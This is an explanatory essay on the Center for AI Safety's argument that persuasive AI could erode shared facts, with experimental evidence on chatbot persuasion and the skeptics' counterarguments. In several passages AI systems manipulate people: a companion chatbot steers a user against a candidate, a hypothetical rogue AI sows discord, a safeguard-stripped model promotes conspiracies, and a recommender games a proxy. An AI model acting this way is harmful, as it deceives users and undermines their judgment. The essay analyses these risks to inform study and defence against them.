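# The Center for AI Safety on persuasive AI and the erosion of consensus reality

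## Where does persuasive AI sit in the Center for AI Safety's list of catastrophic risks?

Persuasive AI is AI that changes what people believe or how they act, whether or not anyone intended it to. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a US non-profit that studies large-scale risks from AI, lists it among the ways AI could cause a catastrophe. CAIS worries that systems that can address millions of people at once, each with a tailored message, could "erode consensus reality". It does not define "consensus reality", but the term presumably means the facts that most people in a society accept and can argue from.

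CAIS has made its case about persuasive AI mainly in two texts. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023) gave the subject about a page in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, a long survey. All three worked at CAIS. Its director, Dan Hendrycks, is a machine-learning researcher who created MMLU, a leading test of language models. Most of their papers address researchers who run experiments on AI, but they wrote this one for a general audience, and a footnote explains that they used imagery, stories and a simplified style for that reason. Accordingly, the discussion of persuasion relies on examples and six references and presents no original data.

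The second text is Hendrycks's textbook, *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society*, in which he reused the survey as the opening chapter. The book came out in 2024 (the imprint page is dated 2025). He wrote it for upper-level undergraduates and postgraduates but assumes no background in AI or philosophy.

### How CAIS defines and sorts the risks

Hendrycks and colleagues define catastrophic risks as events "with devastating consequences for vast numbers of people". Existential risks are the subset from which humanity could never recover. Extinction is the obvious case, but a permanent dystopia would also count, which matters for persuasion because it does not inherently kill anyone. They connect AI manipulation to existential risk by arguing that it could undermine democracy, and that a weakened democracy makes an irreversible totalitarian regime more likely.

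The Center for AI Safety sets no threshold in deaths or money for a catastrophe and gives no probability for the persuasion scenario. Following risk management practice, it asks what could go wrong and lists a wide range of possibilities. It notes that some scenarios are likelier than others and that some are mutually exclusive. Including persuasive AI on the list therefore means that the Center considers the outcome possible and very bad, but does not rank it against other risks, such as an engineered pandemic.

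The Center for AI Safety then sorts the risks by cause, citing a 2016 taxonomy of causes by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy.

| Source of risk | What goes wrong | Kind of cause | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | People use AI on purpose to do large-scale harm | Intentional | Engineered pandemics, propaganda |
| AI race | Competition pushes states and companies to deploy unsafe AI or cede control to it | Environmental or structural | Automated warfare, mass unemployment |
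| Organizational risks | Organizations that build or run complex AI systems have accidents | Accidental | Leaked models, weak safety culture |
| Rogue AIs | People fail to control systems more intelligent than they are | Internal | Flawed goals, power-seeking, deception |

*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* groups harms by their origin, so damage to shared beliefs appears under more than one heading. The chapter on rogue AIs covers "proxy gaming", in which a system pursues a measurable stand-in for what its makers wanted. One example is a social media recommendation system that maximizes the time people spend on the site. It often selects enraging or exaggerated content as a result, and leaves some users with extreme or conspiratorial beliefs, though nobody set out to deceive them. The chapter also includes a hypothetical rogue AI that sows discord in foreign countries by manipulating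 public debate. That AI has a kind of intent, but there is no human culprit. The section titled "Persuasive AIs" covers only the remaining cases, in which people use persuasion as a weapon.

### The neighbors under malicious use

*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* introduces malicious use with the Tokyo subway attack of March 1995, when members of the cult Aum Shinrikyo released poison on several trains, killing 13 people and seriously injuring 5,800. The attack illustrates a pattern common to the whole category, which is that if many people have a dangerous technology, it takes only one of them to cause devastation.

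*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* lists four hazards under malicious use. The first is bioterrorism. The paper cites an estimate that 30,000 people now have the skill and equipment to create new pathogens, and predicts that AI assistants will multiply that number. The second is the deliberate release of AI agents with dangerous goals. The paper's example is ChaosGPT, an open-source project that, one month after GPT-4's release, turned the language model into an agent with instructions to "destroy humanity". It got no further than compiling research on nuclear weapons and posting tweets. The third is persuasive AI, which malicious actors could use to spread disinformation (deliberate falsehoods) and so produce a "fractured and dysfunctional society". The fourth is concentration of power, in which governments or companies use surveillance, autonomous weapons and persuasion to make their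 control permanent.

Persuasion is less self-contained than the other three. Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish "bottom-up" misuse by citizens from "top-down" misuse by those in charge, and persuasive AI allows both. They argue that it means a flood of disinformation if many people have it, and lets governments control what people hear if only a few do. It also contributes directly to the next hazard on the list in two ways. A small group could use persuasive systems, among other tools, to lock in its power. Fear of disinformation, together with fear of bioterrorism and rogue agents, could also drive a government to mass surveillance and to restricting AI to a trusted minority, which Hendrycks and colleagues regard as a path to entrenched dictatorship.

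The executive summary of "An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks" lists three specific risks of malicious use. The third, the use of AI for "propaganda, censorship, and surveillance", combines persuasion and concentration of power in one item. The paper illustrates malicious use with a short story about a leaked biology model and an extremist group, and it has no story about persuasion. The Center for AI Safety's website condenses the paper and keeps "Persuasive AIs" under malicious use, in two short paragraphs.

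### Eroded epistemics, the 2022 version

A year before they helped write the survey, Hendrycks and Mazeika classified the same harm differently in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022). They wrote the paper for AI researchers and gave their universities, Berkeley and Illinois, as their affiliations. They listed eight "speculative hazards and failure modes" that could contribute to existential risk, defined as a risk that could permanently curtail humanity's long-term potential. The third was "eroded epistemics", where "epistemics" means how well people or institutions form their beliefs. Under this heading, they imagined humanity becoming less rational because of a deluge of misinformation (falsehood spread with or without intent) or because of highly persuasive, manipulative AI systems.

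The 2022 paper's appendix gives a fuller account. States, parties and organizations already use technology to win people over to their ideologies, and strong AI could let them run disinformation campaigns customized to each person. AI itself could also produce arguments that work on people's most basic instincts and stir up crowds. Hendrycks and Mazeika warned that all this could make groups worse at reaching decisions, push some people toward extremism, set back moral progress or "erode consensus reality". That last phrase, which is central to the later argument, was therefore already used in 2022 to describe a hazard that could arise with or without a malicious actor.

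What Hendrycks and Mazeika proposed to do about it follows from how they thought about risk. They used a notional equation from hazard analysis:

Risk = Hazard × Exposure × Vulnerability

The multiplication sign only indicates that the factors interact. Applied to persuasion, the hazard would be the manipulative system, exposure would be how much contact people have with it, and vulnerability would be how easily it deceives them. Most AI safety research focuses on the AI system. "Systemic safety", one of the four research areas in the 2022 paper, addresses the system's surroundings and can lower all three factors. Hendrycks and Mazeika gave two examples of what it should reduce, "malicious applications of AI and poor epistemics", treating misuse and bad collective reasoning as separate problems.

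They proposed research that was narrower than the hazard. Under "ML for Improving Epistemics" they suggested machine-learning tools to help political leaders decide well in a crisis, such as systems that forecast geopolitical events or point out inconsistencies in a leader's thinking. Their main example was the Cuban Missile Crisis. They mentioned protection against persuasive AI in one sentence, as a side benefit. They also suggested that detecting dishonest AI would help, since many forms of persuasion are dishonest. In a rough scoring of twelve research problems, they gave most the top mark of three for importance, but gave improving epistemics and cyberdefense two.

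In 2023, persuasive AI moved from being a separate hazard to a branch of deliberate misuse. The change in how the risks were classified probably explains much of this move. The 2022 list had eight separate hazards, and each could have more than one kind of cause. The 2023 list grouped risks by cause, so every hazard had to fit a category. Flawed objectives, deception and power-seeking went under rogue AIs. Enfeeblement, the loss of human skill and control as machines take over the work, went largely under the AI race, and the lock-in of one group's values went under concentration of power. Eroded epistemics partly involved people doing harm on purpose, and malicious use was the closest category for that part.

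The survey's four "proximate causes" are a good teaching device for a broad readership, but they bring back some of the simplification that Hendrycks and Mazeika had argued against in a 2022 paper. There they warned at length against searching for a single "root cause" in complex systems, because doing so leaves out feedback loops and diffuse contributing factors.

The idea that persuasive AI could cause harm without a malicious actor did not disappear completely. At the start of the 2023 section, Hendrycks and colleagues still remark that AIs will become better at manipulating people as they get better at predicting and nudging behavior, but in the next sentence they turn to what malicious actors could do with this. In a closing chapter on how the risks connect, they return to disinformation as one of several ongoing harms that AI could worsen, in this case "to a point where we lose a consensus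 on reality", without mentioning an attacker.

### What the textbook changed

Hendrycks reprints the 2023 section on persuasion almost unchanged, with the same examples in the same order and a few copy-edits. The other changes are in the surrounding text.

One difference is tone. The survey described AI as making disinformation worse "beyond control", while the textbook drops those words and refers to undermining "our ability to reach consensus or sense a shared reality". The textbook's wording is slightly more careful, because a society can lose some of its ability to agree without losing every agreed fact.

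A second change, in the book's introduction, is harder to reconcile with the first chapter, which discusses disinformation as a catastrophic risk seven pages in. In the introduction, Hendrycks leaves out many present harms that he says are "already well-addressed by others", including misinformation, privacy breaches and environmental damage. His subject is novel, large-scale risks that come from advanced systems and that societies are unprepared for.

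The two can be reconciled if he is leaving everyday falsehood to others and keeping only the deliberate, personalized kind that advanced AI would make possible. But he never makes that distinction, and it fits poorly with the rest of the chapter. He starts the section by observing that disinformation "is already a serious issue" and later argues that ongoing harms and catastrophic risks are "deeply intertwined". On that view, misinformation today is the early stage of the catastrophe, so it is odd to leave it to others.

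Hendrycks returns to the subject briefly in a section on systemic safety, the research area from 2022. He names three things that AI could help defend: computer networks, public health and "the information environment". One paragraph on the information environment covers detecting false claims and labeling AI-generated content, and a second covers forecasting tools, an idea that comes from the 2022 proposals. The first paragraph also raises a worry that is missing from the persuasion section. People who cannot tell AI-generated content from real content may stop trusting real content, which could fragment the information environment further. This could happen without anyone lying to a particular person, so the harm again falls outside malicious use, although Hendrycks placed it inside that category two chapters earlier.

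Hendrycks leaves persuasion out of the defenses he lists in the governance chapter. Readers would look for policy on persuasion there, because his introduction says that malicious use corresponds loosely to this chapter. To make societies more resilient, he recommends that governments promote cybersecurity, biosecurity and "AI watchdogs", systems that monitor other AIs for dangerous behavior. He refers back to the systemic safety section for more detail, but repeats only the first two of its three defenses.

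### A smaller place in 2025

Hendrycks's later strategic work gives persuasion even less prominence. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) recast AI risk as a matter of national security and name three threats: rival states that race for dominance, terrorists who use AI to make bioweapons or attack infrastructure, and AI systems that escape human control. This list leaves out persuasion but keeps bioterrorism and unleashed agents, two risks that earlier appeared alongside it.

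Hendrycks and colleagues describe deception as a weapon in the form of a "fog of war machine" that would hide one state's intentions from another, so its target is an enemy command rather than the public. The older concern about shared reality appears as a question in their introduction, "How can society maintain a shared grasp of reality?", and in a subsection on censorship and inaccurate information. That subsection falls under political stability, in the part of their strategy on keeping a country competitive, alongside chip manufacturing and military strength. This placement may reflect their intended readers more than a change of mind, since a strategy for governments naturally starts from enemies and weapons. Even so, the strategy treats the loss of shared facts as a weakness for a state to manage at home and does not include it among its three main threats.

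## How is persuasive AI supposed to destroy agreement on facts?

The Center for AI Safety's fullest version of the argument is still a single page in a 2023 survey by Hendrycks and colleagues. They describe several mechanisms there but do not say which depend on which. *Artificial Influence* (Burtell and Woodside, 2023), published earlier that year, covers much of the same ground at greater length. Thomas Woodside co-wrote both papers, so *Artificial Influence* is a good guide to the reasoning where the survey is brief.

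### The argument in seven steps

1. AI makes disinformation personal and cheap. Social media already has bots, but until recently humans or primitive text generators ran them. A modern language model can write a different message for each recipient, never tires, and could talk to millions of people at once. Hendrycks and colleagues compare the lies this would produce to the "yellow journalism" of the 1890s, when American newspapers pushed for war with Spain because they thought war stories would sell. Some people believe such falsehoods, and others stop believing mainstream sources altogether.

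2. People come to trust the systems that persuade them. By 2023, hundreds of thousands of people were paying for chatbots sold as lovers and friends. A companion of this kind can learn about its user through conversation, or from the user's email and files. Whoever controls it could then deliver tailored falsehoods through a "friend".

3. A few organizations gain control of the information people trust. Only a few have the skills and resources to build the most advanced systems, and they could use them to promote their own version of events. Wide access to AI might have a similar result, because people facing a flood of falsehood may fall back on a handful of authoritative sources.

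4. AI "fact-checkers" become tools of censorship. An authoritarian government could build one that corrects common misconceptions but gives false answers about, for example, certain countries' human rights violations. Even an honest fact-checker carries a danger. The public could come to rely on it entirely to decide what is true, and would then be exposed if it failed or someone hacked it.

5. The AI system that a person uses most determines nearly everything that person believes.

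6. People retreat into ideological enclaves. They no longer know whom to trust, and they fear that anything from outside the enclave might be a sophisticated lie.

7. Cooperation breaks down. This is the point at which Hendrycks and colleagues say that consensus reality erodes. They expect people to become worse at working together, at taking part in civil society and at solving collective action problems, in which everyone would gain from cooperating but each has a reason not to. Deciding together how to reduce the existential risks of AI would be one of the casualties.

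The newspaper episode is a good example of people spreading falsehoods for profit, but a poor example of falsehoods causing a national disaster. The Library of Congress (2024) traces the term "yellow journalism" to the Yellow Kid, a cartoon that ran in both of the New York papers then competing for circulation, so the term did not begin as a name for warmongering. More importantly, Kennedy reports on History.com that the State Department's Office of the Historian, which Hendrycks and his co-authors cite, does not think the newspapers caused the war. It concluded only that they could capture attention and influence how the public reacted.

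Burtell and Woodside argue that an AI system could combine the reach of advertising with the personal touch of a campaign volunteer. A political campaign today can buy advertisements, which reach many people with the same message, or send volunteers to knock on doors, which is personal but slow and expensive. An AI system could also draft many replies and send the one it predicts will persuade best. Opinions usually spread slowly from person to person, but AI could change them quickly by persuading millions of people directly. Burtell and Woodside worry that political institutions are unprepared for such a shock. Automated accounts could also make a fringe view look popular, and people tend to conform to what they think others believe.

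The Center for AI Safety's example of exploited trust is a conversation after a televised debate. A user messages a virtual romantic partner, which asks what the user thought of the debate and then steers the conversation toward doubts about one candidate's competence. Unlike an attack ad, which has to work on a whole audience, the message only has to work on one person whom the system knows well. Companion chatbots can reach a large audience. Xiaoice, a Chinese companion chatbot, had 660 million users between 2014 and 2020. Its conversations averaged 23 turns per session, according to an in-house study, compared with nine for text conversations between humans.

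### In many hands or in few

Hendrycks and colleagues end with two outcomes: a debilitating flood of disinformation if many people have persuasive AI, and government control of the narrative if only a few do.

People in the flooded society cannot agree on basic facts, whereas people in the controlled society may agree about almost everything, because they all hear the same account and have no independent way to check it. "Eroding consensus reality" describes the flood well, but under a successful censor the consensus survives, though parts of it are false. The two outcomes also rely on different steps. Personalized lies and the retreat into enclaves lead to the flood, while centralized information and dishonest fact-checkers lead to control. Trust in chatbot companions could contribute to either.

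It is hard to predict who will end up with the power to persuade. Burtell and Woodside say it depends on AI expertise, money, personal data and regulation. If companies sell persuasion as a service, a buyer may need only money. If governments ban commercial use, the advantage may pass to states and criminals. Training a large model cost millions of dollars when they wrote, but anyone could rent the hardware to run an open model the size of GPT-3 for less than $20 an hour. Anyone who stole a model could copy it without limit. Persuasive AI could therefore start with a few organizations and spread to many.

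Persuasive AI could also let a few people control the narrative, which connects this hazard to concentration of power, the next on the Center's list. The flood of disinformation is the "bottom-up" kind of misuse, and narrative control is the "top-down" kind. If a government restricted AI to a trusted minority to stop the flood, it would give that minority the means to control the narrative. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge this tradeoff and call for a balance between access to AI and governments' powers of surveillance. Most of their specific proposals, such as screening customers before giving them access to dangerous systems, apply to malicious use in general. The only one that mentions disinformation is a suggestion to use AI to detect new disinformation campaigns before they succeed.

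The Center for AI Safety's account of how a regime could make itself permanent relies on more than persuasion. Past totalitarian governments needed millions of citizens as functionaries, and AI could do much of that work for a far smaller ruling group. Such regimes have also often fallen at moments of weakness, such as the death of a dictator, but an AI system that helped run the state would not die. Surveillance and autonomous weapons would deal with people who resisted, and persuasion would presumably reduce the number who wanted to resist.

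### From lost consensus to catastrophe

A country can lose many of its shared facts and still get by, so the argument also needs to show how that loss could lead to catastrophe. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest two ways this could happen.

In one scenario, persuasive AI weakens democracy and leads to permanent totalitarian rule. Elections depend on people persuading one another, and candidates are expected to try. If most of a society's persuasive power moved to machines, Burtell and Woodside argue, people's beliefs might come to depend on the small group running those machines, or on whatever the machines had an incentive to promote. Voters would still choose, but a few people would have shaped their options.

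Persuasive AI could also make other dangers harder to handle, because a divided public cannot easily agree on how to respond to a pandemic, a war scare or a dangerous AI system. CAIS writes in its short summary of the paper that persuasive AI may obstruct collective action against risks to society, including risks from AI.

An equation that Hendrycks and Mazeika used in 2022 makes the second route easier to see. They extended their basic formula for risk by dividing by people's ability to cope with an accident or recover from it:

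Risk = (Hazard × Exposure × Vulnerability) / Ability to cope

They did not apply it to the loss of agreed facts, and neither did Hendrycks in his textbook, so the application that follows extends their work.

Hendrycks explains the formula using the example of a dangerous virus. Masks and smaller gatherings reduce exposure, and vaccination reduces vulnerability. All of these depend on people believing that the virus is real and that the measures work. If people cannot agree on that, exposure and vulnerability both rise, even though the virus itself is no deadlier. The ability to cope also falls, because recovery requires some authority whose instructions most people will accept. If exposure and vulnerability each rose by half and the ability to cope fell by a third, the risk would more than triple (1.5 × 1.5 ÷ ⅔ ≈ 3.4). The figures are invented and the equation is only notional, but they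 show how moderate damage to several factors can compound.

Losing consensus on facts could also make war more likely. Hendrycks and Mazeika argue that better judgment among political leaders would make conflict less likely and so reduce the demand for AI weapons. Leaders who act on persuasive falsehoods, or who answer to a public that believes them, would have the opposite effect.

Hendrycks calculates total risk by adding up the risks from separate hazards. Lost consensus could make nearly all of them somewhat worse, so it might matter a great deal even if its effect on each was small. But if any factor in the numerator is zero, so is the risk, so persuasive AI can cause a catastrophe by this route only by worsening some other hazard. On the route through totalitarianism, the regime would itself be the catastrophe. If nobody could ever remove it, the ability to cope would be zero and the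 risk would be limitless, as Hendrycks and Mazeika say of existential risks in general.

### A disputed election count

A hypothetical election shows how the two outcomes would differ. The governing party leads by 4,000 votes on election night. Two days later, officials find that one district counted a batch of ballots twice. Removing the duplicates gives the opposition a 1,000-vote lead.

In the many-hands version, the officials publish the correction and everyone can read it. Party activists, foreign governments and people seeking advertising revenue all have persuasive AI, and they start using it within the hour. A government supporter who distrusts big cities hears from a chatbot companion that city officials invented the duplicates. An opposition supporter who has complained about the police hears that officers are hiding a second batch. Fake videos of the count circulate, so people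 also dismiss the genuine footage. A court orders a recount and confirms the corrected result, but by then each side has an explanation for why the court is corrupt. The opposition takes office, and nearly half the country is convinced that it stole the election. When an epidemic begins that winter, those people ignore the new government's health advice.

In the scenario where a few people control persuasive AI, the governing party controls the AI assistant that most people use to check facts. People trust the assistant because it has been right for years about medicines, train times and foreign celebrities. When they ask about the election, it replies that officials resolved a technical query in one district, and it labels claims about duplicate ballots as a known falsehood. Most people accept this, so there is no unrest and hardly any disagreement. The government stays in power despite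 losing the election, and it can do the same at the next one.

A flood of persuasive AI content does not change the correct election result, but it destroys people's trust in that result. The damage appears later, when the country needs to act together. Control over information keeps the country calm but removes the main way of getting rid of a bad government. A government that had lived through the flood might also decide that only an official assistant should answer questions about elections, which would create the conditions for control.

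### Links that lack an argument

Hendrycks and colleagues go into the most detail on how AI might influence one person, and spend only a few sentences on how that would cause a society to break down. But rival campaigns aimed at the same people might partly cancel out, and people have other ways to learn about the world. Someone misled by a chatbot about whether their street is flooded can look out of the window. The worry is more plausible for facts that nobody can check in person, such as a national vote count, but Hendrycks and colleagues do not draw this distinction.

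Burtell and Woodside are more careful, saying that public discourse could degrade seriously if AI systems became, for instance, more persuasive than 99% of humans and spread without regulation. They also give reasons why AI might be less persuasive than people. It has no body language or first-hand experience, and many people distrust new technology or the companies behind it. They were also unsure whether people conform to a machine in a private conversation as they do to a group. Hendrycks and colleagues mention none of these doubts in their page on persuasion.

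The claim that people's most-used AI system would determine almost all their beliefs also needs support. That influence would produce enclaves only if different people used systems that gave them different information. If most people used the same few systems, and those gave the same account of an election, heavy use would produce more agreement. Distrust also has opposite effects in the argument, driving people toward a few shared authorities in step 3 and apart into enclaves in step 6. Both could happen, perhaps in different countries, but Hendrycks and colleagues do not say what would determine which one occurs.

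The Center for AI Safety also assumes that people who disagree about facts cannot cooperate. But people with incompatible beliefs about religion and history trade with each other, share hospitals and vote in the same elections. They seem to need agreement only on a narrower set of facts, such as who won the vote, what the law is and whether the water is safe to drink. The argument would be stronger if the Center identified those facts and showed that persuasive AI threatens agreement on them in particular.

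Hendrycks and colleagues say in their introduction that they will describe how small, concrete examples of each risk might escalate into catastrophe. The only story in their chapter on malicious use does this for bioterrorism, tracing each step from the leak of a biology model to millions of deaths. For persuasion, they give small examples, such as the newspapers and the paid companions, and describe the fractured society at the end, but not the steps between them.

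## Does the evidence support the argument?

In experiments with tens of thousands of people, researchers have measured how far a conversation with a chatbot changes someone's opinion and how long the change lasts. The claim that such changes would leave a society without agreed facts has been tested much less thoroughly. It is an inference from these experiments, from elections and from surveys.

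### Persuasive power

Lin and colleagues had more than 2,300 Americans exchange three rounds of messages with an AI system that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. Support for the candidate it argued for rose by two to three points on a 100-point scale, and about a third of that gain remained a month later, according to Vargiu and Nai (2025) in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*. Political advertising probably shifts vote choices by less than one percentage point. Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Are Shockingly Good at Political Persuasion* reports that the AI's effects were larger among about 1,500 Canadians and 2,100 Poles, and largest among 500 people who discussed a Massachusetts ballot measure on psychedelic drugs. Most of those 500 people had presumably thought less about psychedelics than participants in the first experiment had about Trump.

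The effects are larger on policy questions. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) recruited 76,977 British adults to discuss one of 707 political issues with one of 19 language models, for nine minutes on average. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement before and after, and the researchers compared them with people who had no persuasive conversation. The average shift was 9.4 points. The researchers estimated a shift of 15.9 points for the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions, or 26.5 among people who had disagreed at the start. Conversation was also 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message by the same model, which supports Burtell and Woodside's view that persuasion by a machine that can reply is different in kind from advertising.

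In a 2026 follow-up, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues compared models such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 with skilled human persuaders in four experiments with 6,923 people. AI beat 56 elite debaters by 4.6 points, even though the debaters chose the issues, prepared for about eight hours and could win up to £1,000. It beat professional canvassers, who had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers, by 5.9 points. Burtell and Woodside had worried about AI that was more persuasive than 99% of humans. AI has passed that threshold in text conversations between strangers. The researchers estimated that a new persuader, even one drawn from the elite debaters, would have less than a 0.1% chance of outdoing it.

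The AI systems' advantage seems to come from volume. They wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers held the AI to human speed and length, it only tied with debaters who had practiced against it. This advantage is less mysterious than "superhuman persuasion" suggests, but any fast model has it.

Most of the effect had faded when the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later. AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to a level too small to detect. However, these figures are for single conversations on an issue, and CAIS has in mind systems that people talk to every day. It is an open question whether repeated conversations would maintain the effect or add to it.

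People also act on what AI tells them, at least when the action is easy. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) asked British adults to sign real petitions after talking to a chatbot. In the second of two studies, the conversation raised the share who signed by 19.7 percentage points. The chatbot instructions that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. Opinions changed mainly among people who had not supported the cause, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who already did. A campaign could therefore use AI to mobilize its own side without changing anyone's beliefs. That would intensify political conflict, but people would still agree on the same facts as before.

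### Tailored messages

CAIS emphasizes disinformation customized for each recipient, and in 2023 many people expected such customization to make messages more persuasive. Some early experiments supported this. *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (Matz and colleagues) found that people rated AI-written political messages as more persuasive when the messages matched their ideology. The effect on donations was small, about $2 in every $100 for a typical difference in ideology. *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* (Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky, 2024) also found that political advertisements were more persuasive when AI had fitted them to the reader's personality.

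Later results are less favorable. In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) found that customized messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. In the large British study of 2025, Hackenburg and colleagues tried three methods of personalization. In the simplest, they gave the model the participant's initial opinion and reasons for it. In the other two, they trained models on that information plus nine details such as age, gender and party. Personalization added only 0.43 points on average and never more than one point, while two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in their later training differed by 3.5 points in persuasiveness.

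This is a serious but not fatal problem for the argument as CAIS presents it. Nine facts about a person are far less than a companion chatbot could learn from months of conversation and access to email. A chatbot also adapts to what its user says, even without a profile of them, so the comparison probably understates how much tailoring matters. But if nearly the same case works on nearly everyone, a propagandist has little reason to tell each person a different story. They would more likely repeat one detailed argument to millions, which could mislead the public but would do less to divide it into people with separate versions of events.

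### Facts, true and false

People can be persuaded without being deceived. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (Jones and Bergen, 2024) distinguishes rational persuasion, which relies on open argument and evidence, from manipulation, which covertly exploits weaknesses in how people decide. By that definition, much of what these chatbots do looks like rational persuasion. In the 2025 British study, the most successful instruction was to supply facts and evidence, which worked better than storytelling or appeals to moral values.

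Hackenburg and colleagues checked 466,769 claims made by the models and rated 19% as inaccurate overall, and 29.7% in the most persuasive setups. When one version of GPT-4o was told to argue with information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The errors themselves do not seem to have persuaded people, because another model became less accurate but no more convincing when the researchers told it to make things up. A system that has to produce dozens of supporting claims probably runs out of good ones.

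Participants in the 2026 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues did not notice when a persuader made more inaccurate claims. The share of claims that were inaccurate had almost no correlation (0.05) with participants' sense that the persuader had made things up.

Most of these studies concern policy, though, and people can disagree about policy while accepting the same facts. Experiments on conspiracy theories come closer to what CAIS fears. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then randomly assigned them to a chatbot that argued for it or against it. In the first experiment, with 1,092 people and a version of GPT-4o stripped of its safeguards, belief rose by 13.6 points when the chatbot argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 points when it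 argued against it. The ordinary version of GPT-4o, with its safeguards, was about as persuasive in both directions.

On average, then, the truth had no built-in advantage, but developers could give it one fairly easily. Telling the chatbot to use only accurate arguments made it about two-thirds less effective at promoting conspiracy theories but left it about as effective at debunking them. A newer model, GPT-5.2, almost always refused to promote them. After a second conversation corrected the false claims, participants believed the theory less than they had at the start. But the experimenters provided that correction immediately, and a real propagandist would neither correct the claims nor tell the chatbot to be truthful.

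AI can help reduce conspiracy beliefs even when facts are scarce. In *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026) ran experiments within days of the 2024 attempt to assassinate Trump and the 2025 killing of the activist Charlie Kirk. They recruited 472 and 1,042 people who held conspiratorial views of the events. A short conversation with a chatbot reduced belief by about seven points compared with a chat on an unrelated subject. With little known about Trump's attacker, the chatbot relied more on open questions and on arguments for waiting for evidence. The results conflict on whether the benefits carry over to later events. People who had discussed the first attempt on Trump's life were less suspicious about a second one two months later, but the Kirk conversations had no detectable effect on beliefs about a mass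 shooting at a Michigan church.

### Trust in the persuader

CAIS expects people to trust chatbots they treat as friends, and expects whoever controls the chatbots to exploit that trust. The persuasion experiments provide only indirect evidence for this, because they paired people with chatbots they had no prior relationship with. In the first conspiracy experiment, people's trust in AI rose by 0.52 points on a seven-point scale after a chatbot argued for a conspiracy theory, and by 0.37 points after it argued against one. Costello and colleagues measured this before telling participants that the chatbot had misled them. Participants also found the misleading chatbot more collaborative than the one that argued against the theory, perhaps because it agreed with suspicions they already had. A chatbot can therefore gain people's trust while misleading them, at least until someone exposes it.

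In the 2026 experiments, participants also rated AI as more empathetic than professional fundraisers. When they could donate part of a £1 bonus, talking to AI increased the average donation by 21 pence compared with a neutral chat, while talking to a fundraiser increased it by seven. But these results come from ten-minute conversations with strangers, so they are weak evidence about a companion someone has talked to for years. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that text messages from friends can be unusually effective. A chatbot companion might acquire a friend's influence, or real friends might keep an advantage that the experiments could not show because both the AI and the fundraisers were strangers to the participants.

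### Control by a few

The experiments give some support to both outcomes CAIS describes, one in which many people control persuasive AI and one in which few do. Hackenburg and colleagues took Llama 3.1 8B, a free model small enough to run on a laptop, and added a second model that picked the most promising of at least 12 draft replies. This raised Llama's persuasive effect from about six points to nine, matching GPT-4o as released in August 2024. A group with modest resources could do the same, and no company's safeguards would stop it.

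Control by a few could come through the companies that supply the models. Hackenburg and colleagues argue that if both sides in a dispute use the same few systems, the companies that run them gain leverage by deciding which positions their models will argue for. GPT-5.2's refusal to promote conspiracy theories is a benign example of that power. Models can also be biased without anyone deciding that they should be. In Lin and colleagues' experiments, chatbots supporting right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims than those supporting left-leaning ones, across countries and models, even though the researchers had told the chatbots to stick to facts.

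Even researchers who doubt most of the alarm about AI and politics take state control seriously. *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* (2026), by Nyhan, Pan and colleagues, predicts that most people will still read little political news and that lasting changes in public opinion will remain difficult. But it names government control over AI development as one of the areas where AI could have its greatest political effect, because a regime could build its preferred account into the technology. This is a forecast, like CAIS's story of the dishonest fact-checker, but it does not depend on exceptional persuasive skill, because a system can mislead people by leaving something out when they ask it a question.

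Hundreds of millions of people talk to chatbots every week, some of them about politics, so a slanted answer could reach many people. Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* that poorly designed systems could cause "epistemic drift" across a society as they take over finding and summarizing information. They also cite an estimate that AI wrote all or part of about 9% of recent US news articles. However, the experiments fall far short of supporting CAIS's claim that the AI system people use most would determine almost all their beliefs. An effect of 1.9 points after several months shows influence, but much less than CAIS describes.

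### The skeptics' case

The best-known objection to the whole argument is that demand limits how much misinformation people consume. Simon, Altay and Mercier make this case in *Misinformation reloaded?* (2023). They argue that misinformation is already free and plentiful online, yet the average user sees very little of it, and a small group of strong partisans and people who distrust institutions consumes most of it. Making more would not give anyone more time to read it. They calculate that AI would have to increase the appeal of misleading content 20 to 100 times more than that of reliable content to tip the balance. Their evidence comes mostly from rich democracies, and they accept that the effects could be worse elsewhere.

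The 2024 elections went largely as they had predicted. In *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, the Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan examined *WIRED*'s collection of AI uses in that year's elections. They found that half were not deceptive, and that the deceptive ones would have been cheap to make without AI. The security researcher Bruce Schneier agreed with their analysis in *Deepfakes and the 2024 US Election*, and added that people share political material partly as a social signal. The most notorious American case was a fake phone message from Joe Biden, which took a magician 20 minutes and cost $1 to make, according to PolitiFact's *Not the AI election*. AI did not drive the spread of the two big falsehoods of the final weeks, about immigrants eating pets and about hurricane relief, though deepfakes did seem to stir up hostility between the parties.

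*Generative Propaganda* (2025) found that influencers and political consultants often make their use of AI obvious to reduce legal and reputational risks. The supply of AI content has grown since then, and *AI Slop and the Information Ecosystem* (2026), from Columbia SIPA's Institute of Global Politics, describes it as prevalent across most social media. But much of it is made to attract attention or rank well in searches rather than to change political beliefs.

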